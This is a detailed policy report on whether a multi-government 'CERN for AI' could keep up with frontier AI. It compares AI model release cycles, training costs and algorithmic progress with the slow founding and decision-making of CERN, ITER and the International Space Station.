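# Whether an Intergovernmental Project Could Keep Pace with Frontier AI Development

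## Intergovernmental projects and the idea of a joint AI lab

An intergovernmental project is one that several states set up, pay for and oversee together, usually because it costs more than any one of them is willing to spend alone. The best-known examples are scientific: CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, a fusion reactor in southern France; and the International Space Station. Since the late 2010s, researchers and campaigners, and more recently heads of government, have proposed that states build advanced artificial intelligence this way, mostly under the name "CERN for AI".

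A joint AI project would be an organisation that develops advanced AI with funding and oversight from several governments. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, replace their leading models within a year. Intergovernmental projects usually take years to found and often run late. Whether a joint AI project could do better depends a good deal on how its members set it up.

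### The standard parts

States normally start with a founding treaty that sets out the organisation's purpose and membership, who pays and who decides. Signing usually does not bind a state until it also ratifies the treaty through a domestic approval process, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force only once enough signatories have ratified it. The members then have a new legal person that can own buildings, hire staff and sign contracts outside any one member's administration. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, sees this as an advantage for AI research. CERN's convention gives the laboratory privileges and immunities (broadly, exemption from national taxes and from suits in national courts) and provides for direct contributions from governments, which together shield it from political pressure better than any national laboratory is shielded. Inside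 the European Union, three or more member states can use a lighter form by asking the European Commission to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which gets its legal personality from a Commission decision and needs no new treaty.

A council of delegates from the member states makes the main decisions, which include adopting the budget, admitting new members, appointing the head of the organisation and approving large changes of programme. Each state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has only one vote. According to Chatham House, a simple majority decides. These councils meet a few times a year, and delegates generally arrive with instructions from their ministries. A question that comes up between meetings may therefore have to wait for the ministries' instructions and then for the next meeting.

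The council appoints a director-general to run the organisation from day to day. The director-general hires staff, signs contracts and proposes the budget, within limits that the treaty and the council set. Those limits matter a good deal. One council may let the director-general sign a contract worth tens of millions that another would want to review first.

The state that hosts the project's main site usually provides land and permits and signs a separate agreement on the site's status. Governments compete to host because it brings jobs and contracts. The host of a joint AI project would also physically control the computers that hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the other members would have to trust the host's physical security as well as its legal system.

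Members contribute in cash or in kind. Cash goes into a common budget, from which the management buys what the project needs. Contributions in kind consist of finished parts, staff or services. Governments like them because the money is spent in their own countries, but the management then depends on deliveries that it cannot easily reassign. Workshare, a closely related practice, is the division of contracts and tasks among the members, often in proportion to what each contributes.

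Computing time is the natural contribution in kind to an AI project, and the newest European venture already relies on it. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed 800 million euros over five years. The states plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, at public computing centres. This is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running day and night.

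A single decision illustrates how the parts affect one another. Suppose the engineers of a joint laboratory want to double an order of chips because a new design has turned out better than they expected. If the members pay in cash and the sum is within the director-general's authority, the order can go out that week. Above that limit it goes to the council, and if it exceeds the budget it goes on to finance ministries and perhaps parliaments. If the chips are one member's contribution in kind, that member has to agree to supply more. If the change takes work away from another member's companies, its delegate has a reason to vote no. Each of these steps can be justified, since a government ought to know what it is paying for, but a project can include all of them or hardly any.

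### CERN, ITER and the International Space Station

European states founded CERN in 1954 to pool money and expertise for fundamental physics. According to an informal history that Seifert calls a patchwork of inferences, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who did much of the persuading, also wanted a project large enough to stop scientists from leaving for the United States. When Chatham House described the laboratory, it had 23 member states, Israel and 22 European countries. Estonia and Slovenia have since joined. CERN now wants to follow its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, with a far bigger one, as Feresin reported in *CERN's next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe* (2026). The replacement would come in the 2040s, according to Swissinfo's *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries*.

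ITER is an experiment meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release much more heat than it takes to keep the fuel hot. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and they supply most of the machine as finished parts. As of late 2026, it is still under construction, years behind its original schedule.

The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run the International Space Station, a laboratory in low orbit. Crews have lived there continuously since November 2000. It remains in use in late 2026, and NASA plans to bring it down in the early 2030s.

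### The history of the "CERN for AI" label

These three organisations are quite different, and a proposal for something "like CERN" need not copy even CERN very closely. The phrase dates from at least 2018. In *CERN for AI*, CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, uses it to mean publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, together with research and "pre-competitive" development, the stage before companies turn results into rival products. In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues drew up a plan at Stanford University for a multilateral research institute.

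The idea reached a wider public in 2023, as alarm about the risks of AI grew. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had long argued for it, made the case that April in a TED talk and in The Economist. By October, Marcus wrote in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* that this and his other proposals for governing AI were gaining ground with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among dozens of others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote, argued that such institutions might play an important role in making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Supporters wanted different things from a joint laboratory. Chatham House reports that Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, saw it as a controlled, central place for research free of the profit motive. The computer scientist Holger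 Hoos imagined a "beacon" that would attract talent from all over the world. Wright, in a project for a course on AI governance in October 2023, complained that some of the proposals were vague and did not make clear whether they aimed at safer or more capable AI.

The phrase became more ambiguous once politicians took it up. In July 2024 CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, served as the model for both a plan to restrain AI development worldwide and a plan to speed it up in Europe. The first came from the Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaigning organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. Under its scheme, one international facility would carry out the frontier training runs, the long computations on many chips that produce a model. A separate agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that accepted its rules could import large numbers of chips. The second came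 from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources", as CERN does. Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, an op-ed that welcomed her proposal, presents it as a way for Europe to catch up with the United States and China.

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, describes a European laboratory for frontier models that would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Its sequel, *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out the laboratory's institutional design. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for a wider group of mid-sized countries, which it terms "bridge powers", and cites both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Demis Hassabis, the head of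 Google DeepMind, was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other developer agreed. He answered "I think so" and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence came near (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", and concluded that its meaning depends on who uses it. It can mean a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure Europe's computing capacity, or a joint project to build frontier models. This count comes second-hand from a comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and the poster marked the comment as written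 with the AI model Claude. The exact numbers should therefore be treated with some caution, but anyone can confirm the range of meanings by reading the proposals.

### Three kinds of joint AI project

For the question of speed it helps to sort the proposals by what the organisation would actually produce.

A joint frontier lab would train leading models of its own. Juijn and colleagues describe a laboratory that would work alongside private developers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes merging existing frontier efforts into one. He compares today's AI industry to a world where law or distrust keeps builders from teaming up, so one person puts up each building alone, without the time or all the skills to do it well. The difference between the two designs matters for pace. If the leading developers join the project, or if an agreement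 holds back those outside it, there may be nobody left to race, but a new laboratory with private rivals would still have to compete with them. The reply under *A CERN for AI is a distraction* claims, without giving a calculation, that such a laboratory would be two to three model generations behind its rivals unless everybody pauses.

A joint research lab would study AI for safety or another public benefit and leave building the most capable models to others. Chatham House says such a lab could supply things that companies may neglect, such as benchmarks for model robustness, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias. The lab would not need to compete with companies, but it would need access to their newest models and the data behind them. Chatham House expects a delay before outsiders can act on discoveries made inside a company. If the lab takes a year to negotiate access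 to a model, the developer may already have replaced that model.

A shared computing facility would provide chips, buildings, electricity and technical staff, and its users would train the models. The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" come close to this. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported the call for them in July. The operators have to buy hardware before it goes out of date and divide computing time among users, but they can leave the design and release of models to those users.

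Real projects do not always fit one kind. The Élysée presents the European Future AI Initiative as an open, non-profit research lab that will look "beyond large language models" and take on projects too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint lab for work on frontier AI models, meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers and due to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. Judging by its budget, it looks more like a joint research lab, at least at the start. The founders have announced a little over one billion euros for the first phase, while Juijn and colleagues thought a frontier lab would need 30 billion or more, and donated computing time is unlikely to close that gap.

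### What it would mean to keep pace

A model cycle is the time a developer takes from planning one leading model to replacing it with the next. During the cycle, the developer has to decide how many chips to buy, which model design to train, whether to stop a training run that is going badly, and who may use the finished model. The question is whether a body owned by several states could make these decisions in time, and which features of the body's design would determine this.

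Whether a decision comes in time depends on the length of the development cycle. A three-month wait for a council meeting hardly matters to a collider that physicists expect in the 2040s, but it uses up a quarter of a twelve-month cycle. Delay in founding the organisation happens only once, so a project that took four years to set up might still decide quickly afterwards, provided that its treaty did not tie it to the technology of its first year.

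Past intergovernmental projects were slow partly because of their hardware, not only because many governments were in charge. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, and much of that labour went into equipment that nobody had built before. Chatham House points out that GPUs and servers are modular, so an AI facility could grow much faster than the large physics machines did. The record of CERN, ITER and the space station can therefore mislead in either direction. The delays caused by hardware would not carry over to a data centre, but a council that meets every few months would be no quicker at running one.

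## How fast frontier AI moves and what decisions a model cycle needs

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, have each released a new leading model about every three months since early 2025. The table lists their main releases and two of Google's. It omits several models, including OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the actual gaps between releases were often shorter than those shown.

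| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 161 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex (for programming) | 5 February 2026 | 85 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
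| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | 7 April 2026 | 61 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 153 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | |
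| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |

OpenAI's seven intervals between models average 90 days, and Anthropic's average 89. Google left eight months between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was out by the following April. The improvement from one model to the next is not always small. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a 75-day-old model and, by OpenAI's own figures, scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

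A model cycle is longer than the gap between two releases, because a developer works on several models at once. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, gives 18 May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest material it learned from. At most six months therefore passed between that date and the model's release, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in that time. The full cycle also includes a few months of planning and experiments beforehand and two or three months in service after release, so it lasts roughly a year.

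Release dates can also hide progress inside a company. Anthropic's table entries show a five-month gap in the second half of 2026, but *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company had released a smaller model, Claude Opus 5.5, by late September. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, adds that Anthropic's own charts end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above anything the company had released.

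### The steps of one cycle

Chips and buildings take the longest to obtain, so developers arrange them first. A developer buys chips, or rents them from a cloud company, many months before it needs them. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, and expected more than a gigawatt of capacity from it during 2026. Nvidia, the largest chip designer, now releases a new generation about once a year. A buyer who receives chips 18 months after choosing them will probably get outdated ones, unless the contract allows a switch to newer ones.

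Construction times for private data centres vary widely. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it took 122 days in 2024 to convert a disused factory in Memphis into a working cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and 92 more to double it. EuroHPC, Europe's public supercomputing body, has taken far longer to acquire a machine. But Memphis is an extreme case, because the building already existed and gas turbines supplied power before the grid could. At Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI rents capacity, builders broke ground in June 2024 and the first racks of chips arrived about a year later. A site that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs tens of billions of dollars including chips, and a grid connection of that size can take several years.

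Nobody seems to publish figures on how often developers change such plans midway, so we have to rely on examples. Microsoft, for example, paused a billion-dollar data-centre project in Ohio in April 2025.

While the builders work, researchers test ideas in smaller training runs. This testing is practically continuous and uses most of the computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of the models it released.

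Some experiments have to be large, because many new methods help much more in large runs than in small ones, as Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In an example with invented numbers, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. To test such a method, a researcher needs many chips at short notice, and the result may change the plan for the main run. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

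The main training run can take less time and money than building the data centre that houses it. A run of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would need about 70 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 that performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of its peak speed. On 100,000 of these GPUs, the run would take 29 days, and at two dollars per GPU-hour it would cost about 140 million dollars.

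By the same calculation, the European Future AI Initiative's planned 100 million GPU-hours a year would in theory be enough for one such run, with some GPU time left over for experiments. But the run would take more than eight months, even if all the GPUs were in one place, and OpenAI would probably release three leading models in that time.

Things break during a training run. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs, its engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled most of them. When software can't fix a problem, somebody has to decide whether to go back to an earlier point, change the method or stop the run. If 100,000 GPUs sit idle in the meantime, they cost 4.8 million dollars a day at two dollars per GPU-hour.

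After the main run (pretraining), the developer trains the model further, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever leads to good results. This stage takes weeks to months and can matter as much as a new main run. Companies seldom publish its cost. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, released over eight months in 2024 and 2025, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A developer can therefore still change course after pretraining, and often should.

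Safety tests take from days to months. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was now giving some testers only days. Tests cost little compared with chips, but a bad result can change the release plan. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too good at finding security holes for general release. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

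Even releasing a model involves a series of decisions. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI dates the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to 7 October, and it released three cheaper models in the five weeks between.

A council of governments could reasonably vote on the site and the first large order of chips, but voting on each experiment would be impractical. A decision to stop a training run or hold back a model would come too late if it had to wait for the council's next meeting.

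### Growth in cost, computing power and efficiency

In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They estimated that computing power had grown by a factor of four to five a year, which is faster because a dollar buys more computing each year.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data that AI companies normally keep secret, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some frontier models, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's AI law, SB 53. Outsiders had generally assumed more. Kaplan argues that recent gains have come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, though computing power remains perhaps the most important resource.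 Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had estimated algorithmic progress from public data. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and then described each model's capability *C* as

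*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations in training, *k* is the gain in capability from more computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the computing needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate is very uncertain, since *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

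On the same scale, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. With computing power held constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. Methods would then account for a little over half of the progress, which fits Kaplan's account reasonably well. Kaplan has better data, but it is detailed for only one company.

If methods matter this much, a slow research decision can set a project back as much as a slow chip purchase. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 6 each year, a laboratory whose methods are six months out of date needs about 2.4 times as much computing to get the same result. Buying chips quickly would not make up for a committee that took half a year to approve a new training method. Quick research decisions would also help little without spare chips, because some methods show their benefit only in large runs.

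The margin for delay is small. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at the rate of 0.55 units a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index also grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the speedup coming around April 2024.

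### The cost of a delay

Suppose the members of a joint AI project agree on a budget that would pay for a leading model that day. If that cost grows by a factor of *g* a year and the project starts *d* years later, it will need *g*ᵈ times its budget. With the older estimate of 2.4 for *g*, a project that starts 18 months later will need 3.7 times its budget (2.4¹·⁵). If *g* is 3.5, it will need about 6.5 times its budget.

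| Delay | Shortfall if costs grow 2.4 times a year | Shortfall if costs grow 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 18 months | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 13.8 | 42.9 |

CERN's council normally meets four times a year and ITER's twice, so a proposal that just misses a meeting waits about three months at CERN and six at ITER. If the delegates send it back for more work, it waits that long again. OpenAI released three leading models between mid-May and mid-November 2026, about the time between two ITER council meetings. The first two rows of the table suggest that a single postponement would not ruin a joint project. Several in a row would, as would a long founding period with the budget fixed at the start.

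The timing of payments matters too. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed should spend about 11 per cent of its three-year budget in the first year and 63 per cent in the third. Equal yearly payments, which finance ministries tend to find easier, would give it only about half of what it needed in the third year.

The formula applies only to a project that aims to match the frontier. A project that kept its original target would gain from waiting. If methods improve sixfold a year, then after 18 months the same capability takes about a fifteenth of the computing, provided the project can learn the new methods, which companies do not always publish. The growth factor may also change. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with fairly modest final training runs, the cost of those runs may be growing by less than a factor of 2.4 a year.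 But experiments take most of the computing, and their cost could keep rising.

### AI's share of AI research

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, and the cycle may shorten as that part grows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this inside Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, concludes from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

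The forecasting group AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's report, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

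Their record gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. The speed-up at Anthropic also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR had access to the company and nostalgebraist did not, but METR's 80 per cent is a guess, so there is better evidence for the doubling than for its cause.

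How long the speed-up lasts depends on its cause. A late benefit from reinforcement learning would come only once, while AI that improves AI research could speed up each cycle more than the last. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. In that case a joint project's budget shortfall need not grow any faster, but its plans would go out of date sooner. If the cycle shrank from twelve months to six, a three-month wait for a council meeting would take up half the cycle instead of a quarter.

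## How long founding agreements take

The longest delay for a joint AI project would probably come before its council first met. Founding an intergovernmental organisation normally starts with each government giving its delegates a mandate that sets out what they may offer and what they must obtain. The delegates negotiate a text and initial it to fix the wording. Ministers sign it some months later, after lawyers and translators have checked it. Each state then ratifies the treaty and sends proof to a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps track of ratifications. Strictly speaking, the organisation cannot hire anyone until enough states have done so.

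The table gives the dates for seven organisations. Three have not been mentioned earlier in this report: the SKA Observatory, which is building radio telescopes in South Africa and Australia; the European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron laboratory in Sweden; and European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg. The date of a first proposal is a little arbitrary, because scientists usually discuss a machine for years before governments consider it. The durations in the last column therefore start from the first formal talks between governments.

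| Organisation | First proposal | Formal talks begin | Signature | In force, or legally founded | Building begins | Proposal to founding | Talks to founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | December 1951 | July 1953 | September 1954 | May 1954 | 4 years 10 months | 2 years 9 months |
| ITER | November 1985 | 2001 | November 2006 | October 2007 | 2010 | 21 years 11 months | about 6 years |
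| Space station | January 1984 | 1986 | September 1988; new agreement January 1998 | January 1992 (US and Japan only); new agreement March 2001 | November 1998 (first launch) | 17 years 2 months | about 15 years |
| SKA Observatory | 1993 | October 2015 | March 2019 | January 2021 | July 2021 | about 27 years | 5 years 3 months |
| ESS | 1999 | 2009 | none (EU decision) | August 2015 | September 2014 | about 16 years | about 6 years |
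| European XFEL | 2001 | 2005 | November 2009 | September 2009 (German company) | January 2009 | about 8 years | about 4½ years |
| EuroHPC | March 2017 | January 2018 | none (EU regulation) | October 2018 | 2020 (first machines ordered) | 1 year 7 months | 9 months |

### The founding of CERN

Seifert, retelling CERN's history for the AI debate, counts almost four and a half years from the first speech to ratification. The dates in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), by Kowarski, a physicist who helped found the laboratory, give a total of nearly five years. In December 1949, at a conference in Lausanne, a French official read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie proposing a European laboratory with more money than any single country could provide. The following June, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, authorised its head of natural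 science, Pierre Auger, to pursue the idea. UNESCO gave him hardly any money, and Italy, France and Belgium together pledged about 10,000 dollars.

Auger then took the unusual step of picking physicists from several countries as personal advisers, rather than asking governments to appoint delegates. The advisers worked out the aims, the cost and the first steps, so governments had a complete agenda when they met formally in December 1951. The advisers also proposed founding the organisation in two stages, with a small provisional body to plan the machines and a permanent one to build them.

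Eleven governments signed the provisional agreement, most of them in February 1952. It needed only five states and 100,000 dollars in contributions to enter into force, and it had both in less than three months. Kowarski attributes this speed to the small sums involved. States that had signed but not ratified could participate fully in the meantime. Some ratified late, including Greece, which ratified the eighteen-month agreement in January 1954, half a year after the members had begun signing the permanent convention.

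The provisional council chose Geneva as the site in October 1952, within six months of its first meeting. Its staff had sent the same questionnaire to the authorities in Copenhagen, Geneva, Arnhem and Longjumeau, near Paris, and compared the answers. The council left the theoretical physicists in Copenhagen for the first few years, which gave the strongest rival a share of the project.

Nine states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, according to CERN, and the other three followed by the end of the year. Ratification took until September 1954. Officially the council could only plan during those fifteen months, but it moved staff to Geneva on the basis of a "moral commitment", commissioned detailed drawings and began excavating the site on 17 May 1954. If ratification had failed, the members would have wasted the money spent on this work. Instead, the permanent organisation started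 with 120 staff and designs for two accelerators.

To enter into force, CERN's convention needed seven ratifications, including Switzerland's, from states that together paid at least 75 per cent of the budget. The seventh state ratified on 19 July 1954, but those seven paid only 45 per cent, so the convention had to wait for larger contributors. France and West Germany, which paid another 42 per cent between them, both ratified on 29 September, and CERN came into existence that day.

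### Why ITER and the space station took longer

Diplomacy accounts for only the last part of ITER's 22 years. Roberts, who ran the American government's international fusion programmes, writes in *The ITER Agreement* that the members worked mainly on the science and the design until about 2000, and on money, governance and law from 2001. A joint AI project would hardly need fifteen years of design work, because several companies already know how to train a frontier model. But its members would still have to agree on money, governance and law, which took ITER's members about six years.

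The space station's partners lost time by negotiating separately at first. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* (Ferrazzani and Farand, 2014) describes how the talks began in 1986 as separate negotiations between the United States and each partner. Whenever one partner obtained a change, the American delegation had to travel to the other capitals to get it accepted. At the end of 1987 the Americans agreed to negotiate a single text in joint sessions, and the partners signed it nine months later.

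The partners then had to repeat much of this process. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the 1988 agreement entered into force in January 1992, and then only between the United States and Japan. Canada and Europe never brought it into force. Russia joined the legal discussions in 1993, and NASA explains that the partners replaced the agreement in 1998 largely to bring Russia in. A joint AI project could easily have to renegotiate for the same reason, since a government that stayed out at first might want to join once the project looked serious.

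### Cadarache against Rokkasho

Canada, France, Spain and Japan all offered sites for ITER, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics. In November 2003 the European Union's ministers chose Cadarache, in southern France, and after Canada withdrew, the only other candidate was Rokkasho, in Japan. The six members met near Washington that December, hoping to decide quickly, but they split evenly. China and Russia supported the European site, and South Korea and the United States supported the Japanese one. The ministers announced that they had "two excellent sites" and asked for more studies. The EU's research news service, CORDIS, reported the outcome in *Decision on ITER postponed until February at the earliest*. The decision came in June 2005.

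Experts spent part of those eighteen months studying earthquake risk and the distance of about 100 kilometres between Cadarache and the port where the largest components would arrive, but their studies didn't change anyone's position. In March 2004, The New York Times (2004) reported that the American energy secretary had called the Japanese site superior and that the French prime minister had threatened to build the reactor without Japan's supporters. French newspapers saw the American position as a reward for Japan's help in Iraq.

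The members could have tried to win over one country and outvote the other two. ITER says in its own history of the contest that a four-to-two majority was not desirable for the project. This is understandable, because the losers would have had to help pay for a machine on a site they had opposed. But avoiding a majority vote meant that any member could hold out for as long as it liked.

The EU's readiness to proceed without Japan and the size of the compensation it offered seem to have ended the deadlock. In November 2004 the EU signalled that it was ready to build ITER with China and Russia alone. It still preferred an agreement, and its negotiators had a mandate for a deal that would put ITER at Cadarache, keep all six members and include a "broader approach", a package of other fusion projects to compensate the loser, according to Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will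 Forge Ahead* (2005). The EU agreed to pay half of the construction cost of roughly 5 billion dollars, and the other five members 10 per cent each. Japan would get 20 per cent of the industrial contracts and supply 20 per cent of the scientists, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). The EU also promised to support a Japanese director-general and to help pay for fusion research in Japan. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* adds that some headquarters functions could go there too.

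It is unclear whether the threat or the compensation mattered more. ITER says the threat had "a sobering effect", while the project's Japanese team leader said at the time that Japan gave way because further delay would hurt ITER. Either way, the members traded away part of the workshare before the project had a director-general who could object.

The site of a joint AI project could be just as contentious, because the host would have physical control of the model weights. But the project would be easier to divide between countries. The SKA's members settled their dispute over the site in 2012 by agreeing to build in both South Africa and Australia, and an AI project's computing centres can be in several countries as long as each large training run has enough chips in one place.

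After the site decision, ITER's negotiators took another eleven months to initial the treaty. The members signed it six months later, and ratification took eleven more months. All seven members (India had joined in December 2005) had to ratify, and China was the last to do so, according to CORDIS's *ITER agreement activated*.

### Ways round ratification

A treaty enters into force only once the slowest required state has ratified it, so requiring fewer ratifications helps only if the slow states are not among those required. For the 1998 space station agreement, only Japan, Russia and the United States had to ratify. Japan and the United States did so within ten months, but Russia took more than three years. These dates come from the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, under *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998). The database lists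 no British ratification, so the agreement would still not be in force if every signatory had had to ratify.

Governments have found several ways to start work sooner. CERN's provisional council is the most cautious, because its members committed little money before the permanent treaty took effect. By September 1954 they had spent 3.7 million Swiss francs, about 3 per cent of the 130 million they expected to spend over seven years. That was too little to buy an accelerator, but the approach may suit AI better, because a provisional laboratory could rent chips instead of waiting for a building. Three per cent of the 30 billion euros that Juijn and colleagues wanted for a European laboratory is 900 million, which at the rental prices used earlier would cover several training runs of 10²⁶ operations, though not the far more expensive experiments that go with them. Intelsat, the satellite organisation,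 also started under an interim agreement, in 1964.

Provisional application allows larger commitments. On the day they signed the ITER treaty, the members also signed an arrangement to carry it out as far as possible before ratification. That afternoon, an interim council met for the first time and empowered the director-general nominee to start running the organisation, according to the IAEA's *ITER ITA Newsletter* (2006). The space station's partners made similar arrangements in 1988 and 1998, and Europe relied on them the longest. Verdragenbank lists the 1998 agreement as entering into force for most of the European states in June 2005, while Ferrazzani and Farand, who worked on it as lawyers for the European Space Agency, put the date in early 2007. On either date, Europe had already spent many years building its laboratory module without a treaty in force.

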